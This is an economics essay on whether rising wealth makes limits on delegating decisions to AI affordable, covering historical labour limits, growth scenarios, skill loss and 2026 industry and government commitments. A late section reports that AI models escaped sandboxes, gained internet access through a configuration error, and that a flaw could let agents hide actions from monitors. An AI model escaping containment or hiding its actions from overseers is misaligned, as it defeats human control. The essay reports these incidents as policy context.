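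| Year | All 14 countries | Europe | US, Canada and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 3,131 | 3,191 | 2,911 |
| 1913 | 2,750 | 2,774 | 2,661 |
| 1929 | 2,230 | 2,223 | 2,285 |
| 1950 | 2,132 | 2,155 | 2,047 |
| 1973 | 1,874 | 1,871 | 1,884 |
| 2000 | 1,627 | 1,572 | 1,833 |

Working hours nearly halved, partly because pay rose. In the data for 1870 to 1900, workers who earned 10% more per hour worked about 1.2% less each week, or some 40 minutes. At that rate, doubling someone's pay would shorten their week by only about 8%.

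That is too little to explain the biggest drop in hours. About a third of the total decline came between 1913 and 1929, when the average week fell from 57 hours to just under 48. By the relation above, wages would have had to quadruple in those 16 years to produce that drop. Huberman and Minns point instead to political and social pressure after the First World War, when the new ILO urged every country to adopt a standard working day. They also found that in Europe in the 1890s, countries where more people voted had shorter hours at a given wage.

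Dasdan cites the same study for the claim that the decline in hours has essentially stalled since the 1970s. That is true of the United States, Canada and Australia, where hours fell by less than 3% between 1973 and 2000. In Europe they fell by 16%. The average American worked 1,878 hours in 2000 and the average German 1,463, although both countries were rich, so wealth allows shorter hours without causing them. Huberman and Minns trace much of the difference to before 1913, and note that North Americans worked longer where pay within an occupation was more unequal, perhaps to keep up with better-paid neighbors. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, disputes their method and uses New Zealand's history to defend legislation as a way of shortening hours.

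The series can also be used to estimate how much output restraint sacrifices. Someone who still worked 3,131 hours a year at today's productivity would produce up to 1.9 times as much as someone who works 1,627. By that measure, rich countries gave up nearly half of their potential output by shortening hours. The true loss was smaller because, as Pencavel found, tired workers produce less per hour. It was still large, though people rarely think of it as a sacrifice. The gap grew by an average of about half a percent a year, and every rival was giving up something similar.

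### Three reasons it might not happen again

People may doubt that rising wealth will make limits on AI affordable because they think AI will not make societies much richer, that it will do so without raising wages, or that the cost of restraint will rise along with the gains. The first and last reasons conflict, since the last assumes large gains and the first denies them.

The best-known case for a small gain is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which appeared in a journal in 2025. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on those tasks:

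4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

This is the productivity gain over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. The estimate relies on experiments with early AI tools, which have improved greatly since, and it leaves out entirely new products. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, is less pessimistic. It projects that automation will speed up growth, but so slowly that output would be only 4% higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060. The tasks still done by people limit the gains from automating the others, much as in Amdahl's law. By contrast, the software company studied by He and colleagues had a 46% gain in a single year, although nobody knows what the extra code was worth.

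If Acemoglu is right, growth from AI will do little to make limits on delegation more affordable, but the limits will cost little anyway. A country that gave up the entire gain from AI would lose less than 1% of its output in ten years. His claim therefore weakens both the reassurance that rising wealth will pay for limits and the objection that limits cost too much.

The claim about wages has more theory behind it than evidence. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Output grows with the supply of computing power, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. The economy could be immensely rich while most of the income went to the owners of computers. So far the data show little change in wages. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard,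 in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to their pay records. Workers saved an average of 3% of their time by using AI chatbots, but the effect on earnings was indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out changes larger than 1%. This result is as consistent with small gains from AI as with large gains that don't reach wages.

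If Restrepo's model proved correct, the country could afford a limit on delegation to AI, but many of its households could not. Suppose national income rises from 100 to 220 while wages stay at 60 and owners receive the other 160. If a limit raises prices by 5%, wage earners lose about 3 and owners about 8. Taxing owners another 2% of their income would fully compensate wage earners. The country could afford this, but owners might have enough power to prevent it. Wage earners might not need compensation, since a rule that reserves work for people also raises demand for their labor.

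The remaining claim, that restraint becomes more costly as AI improves, is the most serious. The insurer that had to reserve a tenth of its work for people illustrated it, and Jones and Tonetti's model suggests that a whole economy could be held back in the same way. *The AI Layoff Trap* gives a reason to discount this loss, since part of each firm's gain from automation is sales taken from its rivals. But nobody can consistently accept both this claim and Acemoglu's estimate that the gain from AI is small, because forgoing a small gain costs little.

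### Twenty years at 4% and at 10%

Suppose, hypothetically, that a country that limits delegation grows by 4% a year and one that does not grows by 10%. China grew at about 10% a year for three decades, but it was catching up with richer countries, and no country at the technological frontier has come close to that. In this table, both countries start with an income of 1.

| Years | With limits (4%) | Without limits (10%) | Restrained income as a share of unrestrained |
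|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 57% |
| 15 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 43% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 33% |

After 20 years the restrained country is 2.2 times as rich as it is now. If pay kept pace, someone who earns $40,000 today would earn about $88,000. In absolute terms, the country can afford its limit. But its income is only a third of what it could have been, and the income it gives up each year is by then 4.5 times its income at the start.

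The loss is so large because the limit slows growth. A limit that took 5% off income once, and left growth alone, would make the country reach any given income about 16 months late, and that delay would never lengthen. Most labor standards probably had this kind of one-time effect, since a mill with a ten-hour day could buy better looms as fast as one with a twelve-hour day. A limit on using AI for insurance claims would probably have the same kind of effect. A rule that kept AI from running laboratories or directing investment would be more likely to slow growth, because the next year's improvements depend on those decisions. The income lost to a limit may therefore depend more on which work it covers than on how much.

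### Absolute and relative affordability

Whether the restrained country in the table can afford its limit depends on what its wealth is compared with. Its voters may compare their lives with what they had before, and they would be more than twice as rich. A rival's generals or exporters would compare the two countries and see the restrained one falling further behind every year.

Rising wealth doesn't change how much a firm gains by delegating. If both firms become richer, so that every number in their payoff table rises by 10, a firm whose rival limits delegation gets 13 by limiting it too and 14 by delegating. A firm whose rival delegates gets 10 by limiting delegation and 12 by delegating. In both cases the firm still does better by delegating, by exactly as much as before. But a firm that limits delegation while its rival doesn't now gets 10 instead of 0, so it can survive.

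Rising wealth makes a limit on delegation to AI easiest to accept when the limit binds every country. No country then falls behind, and voters who are richer than their parents may not miss the income they forgo, much as few Europeans want the 70-hour week back. The limit still needs enforcing, because growth does not reduce the gain from breaking it. If the limit binds only some countries, wealth helps little, because the others pull ahead however rich the restrained countries become.

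This overlooks that voters also compare themselves with people abroad. East Germans grew richer during the 1950s, but about 2.7 million of them left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built a wall to stop them. Many wanted political freedom as much as higher pay. In the 1930 essay that forecast the 15-hour week, Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have from needs they satisfy only by being ahead of others, and he thought the second kind might be insatiable. Workers in the restrained country might be content with $88,000 until they saw workers abroad earning $269,000.

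Falling slightly behind rivals also does less harm than the argument suggests. Germans work 22% fewer hours than Americans, and Germany has remained a rich exporter. If a limit on delegation slowed a country's growth from 5% a year to 4%, its economy would be 17% smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, a gap within the range some countries already accept for more leisure. Most of the disagreement about affordability is about how much a limit would slow growth. Someone who expects a loss of one percentage point a year can believe that a single wealthy country could keep a limit by itself, while someone who expects a loss of six points has to conclude that countries would either adopt a common limit or have none.

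### Whether richer people want human decisions

Wealth would help most if it changed what people wanted, as it did for the Vietnamese parents. As people grow richer they buy more leisure, education and health care, and they might also come to prefer a human doctor, teacher or judge. People already pay for concerts although recordings are nearly free, and for handmade furniture although factories make sturdier tables. In Restrepo's model, people may also keep some work that growth does not depend on.

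Opinion polls give mixed evidence on whether wealth makes people wary of AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. But China and Indonesia have been growing fast, and people there may associate any new technology with rising incomes. Within the United States, people with more money and education tend to be more favorable to AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if wealth itself made people wary.

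Wanting a person's company is also different from wanting a person's judgment. A patient may want a nurse at the bedside but prefer that software read the scan. Rich investors put their savings into index funds, which follow a formula, because the funds cost less and usually do better than managers who pick shares.

If richer people do want more decisions made by humans, they can buy them for themselves by hiring a human lawyer or choosing an insurer with human staff, and that would keep some people employed. It would not put a person in charge of a poor claimant's file, or of the ministry that decides what insurers must pay for. Child labor was different because each parent who kept a daughter out of the mill reduced it by one child, and enough such parents nearly ended it. Gradual disempowerment concerns what banks, armies and governments delegate, and few people can change that with their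 own purchases. People who want human judgment in those institutions have to vote for rules that require it.

### Wealth that comes from delegation

The wealth that paid for shorter hours came largely from steam, electricity and better machines, none of which the Factory Acts forbade. If AI's wealth comes from delegation, a limit on delegation would cut off the income that was supposed to make the limit affordable. A country that adopted the limit could not then count on soon being 6.7 times as rich.

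The objection is right about that number, but the restrained country still has its 2.2. Some of that growth could also come from AI. Claims handlers could still use tools that help them decide faster, and researchers could let AI run an analysis and then choose the next experiment themselves.

Whether a country can afford such an arrangement depends on how much of the gain from AI it would keep, and economists do not yet have a good estimate of that. It would not need to keep all of it. If people using AI as a tool could keep growth at 8% while full delegation brought 10%, the restrained country would be 4.7 times as rich after 20 years and would have 69% of its rival's income. If growth were only 4%, its citizens could still afford the limit, but its government would have to persuade its rivals to accept the same limit.

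## Fewer suppliers, less time and harder reversal

Governments that wanted a common limit on delegation to AI would have an advantage, because the most capable AI comes from a handful of companies that could build the limit into what they sell. In 1833, Parliament had four inspectors for roughly 3,000 textile mills, and each mill's owner could decide for himself whether to cheat. But AI is improving much faster than Parliament learned to regulate mills, and an organization that has handed its decisions to AI may have nobody left who can take them back.

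### A limit built into the product

Labor law has regulated suppliers before. Britain's Factories Act of 1937 banned the sale of new power-driven machines for factory use unless certain dangerous parts, such as the set-screws on their shafts, were covered or sunk. The rule protected workers even in factories that inspectors never visited.

AI companies already put similar limits on delegation in their contracts. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as insurance, credit and employment without human review. Anthropic asks for review by a qualified person in similar fields when the results go to consumers. These limits cover many firms that no legislature has yet regulated.

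Enforcement is much easier with only a few suppliers. Suppose 1,000 insurers would each gain 100 by delegating freely, and an inspector can check 50 of them a year. The chance of detection is 5%, so the fine has to exceed 2,000 to deter them. Now suppose the insurers buy their AI from five suppliers, and each insurer would pay its supplier an extra 10 for a product that doesn't limit delegation. Each supplier would gain 2,000 from its 200 customers. If the inspector can check all five suppliers every year, the fine still has to be just over 2,000, but there are five firms to watch instead of 1,000.

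The maker of a machine could sink the screw into the metal, but an AI company can't see what happens to its product's answers. A request to assess a claim looks the same whether a handler reads the reply or a script forwards it to the claimant. The supplier could sell a claims system that releases a decision only after a reviewer has opened the file, but an insurer could copy the system's recommendation into other software and skip that step. Suppliers also earn more when customers delegate more, so they have little reason to look closely at how customers use the answers.

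### Models that anyone can run

An insurer can avoid the suppliers by using an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain decisions, a user with modest skills can often undo this with further training.

How long a supplier's limit would hold depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about a year in 2024 and at about three months, on average, in October 2025. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The gap may have widened again since. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a September 2026 newsletter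 essay by Alberto, argues that two American companies dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up.

The size of the lag between closed and open models matters little here, because most delegated tasks, such as settling a routine insurance claim, don't require the best model. Open models will be good enough for these tasks some months after closed ones are. A limit built into closed products therefore only delays delegation, and once open models can do the work, the law has to bind the insurer itself.

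Even so, most firms would probably keep buying from a large supplier, for the same reasons that they rent software instead of writing it. An insurer is also a licensed business with assets to lose, so it is unlikely to run an altered model in secret. Supplier rules could cover the firms that delegate by default, and inspectors could concentrate on the few that go out of their way to avoid those rules.

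The rapid spread of AI capabilities also weakens the argument that a country must drop its safeguards to win the AI race. Abiri calls this belief "Regulation Sacrifice" and objects that a lead lasting only months is not worth a permanent loss of safety. By the same reasoning, a country that limited delegation could lift the limit and catch up if it had to. His objection is weaker if AI begins to speed up its own development, because a lead of a few months might then grow.

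### Fewer attempts at a workable rule

Britain appointed its first salaried factory inspectors 31 years after its first factory act, and took another 17 years to pass a law on hours that they could enforce. The ILO's conventions followed 69 years later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

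METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. The table applies these rates to two pieces of lawmaking under way in 2026 and shows how many times longer the tasks would become in the meantime.

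| | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4.2 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law on firing, from signature to taking effect (9 months) | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| The Geneva experts' mandate on autonomous weapons (2 years) | about 300 | 53 | 13 |

The spread within each row is a fair measure of how little anyone knows about the coming years. METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated recent values by a fifth or less, which sets the trend back only about a month at the fastest rate. A bigger problem is that the tasks are mostly software work and the figures are for a 50% success rate, which no insurer would accept for handling claims.

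Firms also take time to reorganize around a technology that already works. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that their share took another two decades to reach about half, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings. Firms don't need new buildings to use AI, and the software company that He and colleagues studied changed its habits within a year. But an insurer with thirty-year-old computer systems will change more slowly.

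Parliament was slow mostly because it lacked the will to act. When ministers wanted a factory law in 1833, a royal commission started work in April and the act passed in August. When the Court of Exchequer allowed relays in early 1850, Parliament changed the law that summer. A limit on delegation also stays current longer than many technical rules. A threshold based on computing power goes out of date as chips and methods improve, but a law requiring a person to approve each firing applies to any model, though the penalty may have to rise.

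Legislators may not have time for several failed attempts at limiting delegation to AI. The acts of 1802, 1833 and 1844 each had a defect that mill owners exploited for years before Parliament repaired it. If most insurers reorganize their claims departments within five years, legislators would have time for perhaps two attempts.

### Taking decisions back

The failures in Britain did little lasting damage to the mills, because an owner could change the working day by posting a new timetable. Britain could therefore restore its limits on hours soon after the First World War. The children who had missed school in the meantime never got those years back, but the next group could benefit as soon as the law improved.

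A firm that delegates its decisions may also lose the ability to make them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss to begin before AI takes over, as firms stop training people, and people stop studying, for work they expect AI to do. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more likely.

Aviation provides some of the best evidence on what happens to skills that people seldom use. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and read their instruments fairly well, but they did worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of the plane's position and recognizing that an instrument had failed. That is discouraging for offices, where nearly all the work people hand over to AI is mental.

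Skills may fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies but still performed some without it. The share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before adoption to 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the clinics did not assign patients at random, and the workload rose over the same period, so some of the fall may have other causes.

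An organization may be harmed more by a lack of new experts than by existing experts getting out of practice. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in a study for Anthropic, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterward, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. The study covered a single short session, so it can't show the effects of years of such work.

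A few organizations have tried to return to work they had handed over to technology. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that stopped using software that had handled its clients' fixed assets for years. Its staff then found that they no longer understood much of the underlying task. The US Navy dropped training in navigation by the stars in the 2000s and brought it back in 2015, out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. It could do this because the skill was narrow, textbooks described it fully and other institutions still taught it.

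How long a return to human work takes depends on how many skilled people remain. Suppose an insurer needs 1,000 claims handlers, and each experienced handler can train two newcomers a year while working. If the insurer has kept 100 handlers, it has 300 after one year and 900 after two, and reaches 1,000 during the third. If it has kept ten, it reaches 1,000 during the fifth year, and if it has kept one, during the seventh. If it has kept none, it must hire handlers from competitors, which works only if they have kept some of theirs.

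This gives a minimum human share of the work a value that the payoff table leaves out. Even a rule that reserved a tenth of claims for people would keep enough handlers to rebuild the department within three years. Waiting is also riskier than acting early, because a government can lift an unnecessary limit faster than it can restore a profession. The argument assumes that somebody will want people to make the decisions again. If AI systems settle claims fairly and well, losing the skill may matter as little as losing the skill of spinning by hand.

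### Whether AI could help rivals agree

Victorian reformers did their drafting, negotiating and checking by hand. Intent-aligned AI could do much of this work for every party at once, in any language and at little cost, which might make up for some of the lost time.

AI may be good at finding wording that people can accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had an AI system read the opinions of small groups on divisive political questions and draft a statement for each group. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But the participants gave up nothing by agreeing, while an insurer that signs a limit on delegation gives up money.

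AI might even let firms keep an agreement without inspectors or fines. Suppose the two firms in the payoff table each hand their choice to a program, and each program can read the other. Both firms use a program that limits delegation if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise delegates. Each firm then gets 3. If firm A switches to any other program, firm B's program delegates and A gets at most 2, so neither firm gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz described this result, which he called program equilibrium, in 2004.

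The agreement depends on each program controlling its firm. Firm A could submit the cooperative program but run its claims department on another, so checking this would require the same access to logs and records that an inspector would need. The firms would also be letting software decide how much to delegate.

AI helps most where the parties already want the agreement. If the penalty is only large enough to make firms comply when they trust their rivals to comply too, AI systems that quickly assured each firm of its rival's compliance could keep the rule from collapsing. AI-assisted audits would help in the same way.

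But an intent-aligned system does what its owner wants, and the owner may want to cheat. A local attorney needed years to find the flaw in the act of 1844. An AI system could search a new law for such flaws in minutes, either for the drafters or for the firms the law binds. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence lawmakers and public opinion, and AI would help them do so.

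Better advice also does not change the payoffs. A firm that earns 4 by delegating alone and 3 by holding back can already see that delegating alone earns more. In Geneva, the Russian delegation stopped the conference from adopting an agenda, and faster drafting would not have removed its objection.

### What companies and governments have held back in 2026

Some AI companies have slowed down since the summer, mostly after accidents. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment it was running in. In September another model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

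That pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defenses, and the agents found several ways out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The two organizations had not verified OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI had its own reasons to contain its models, much as commanders have their own reasons not to shoot down friendly aircraft, so the pause is weak evidence about whether rivals can hold one another to a promise that goes against their individual interests.

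Amodei's proposal goes further by asking competitors to slow down together. In September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the idea. He thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public but that research was unlikely to slow.

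Having few suppliers seems to have helped here, since OpenAI almost immediately matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. Keeping such a promise is harder. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Limits on pace also raise the antitrust problem. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks governments may have to grant exemptions for cooperation on safety.

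In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add up to 84 days.

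Anthropic has promised to keep one kind of work from its newest model for two weeks. This is the only one of the companies' new commitments that resembles a limit on delegation, and it doesn't stop Anthropic from giving that work to the previous model.

The White House accord of September 29 has more signatories and different terms. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord creates no binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) says that Washington was considering giving it legal force. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the administration as preferring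 to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so an insurer could still delegate every claim to a model that passed the audits.

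The talks between the United States and China have come closest to addressing delegation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to warn each other of serious incidents. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command," according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

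Bessent announced afterward that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. That would limit delegation between the two strongest military rivals, which is the hardest case for the labor precedent. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had similarly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the Trump meeting, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is less specific and quotes Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough in the meeting, which came days after Washington tightened its restrictions on chips.

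Bessent described the agreement in two different ways in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target. The second would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every strike in it to software.
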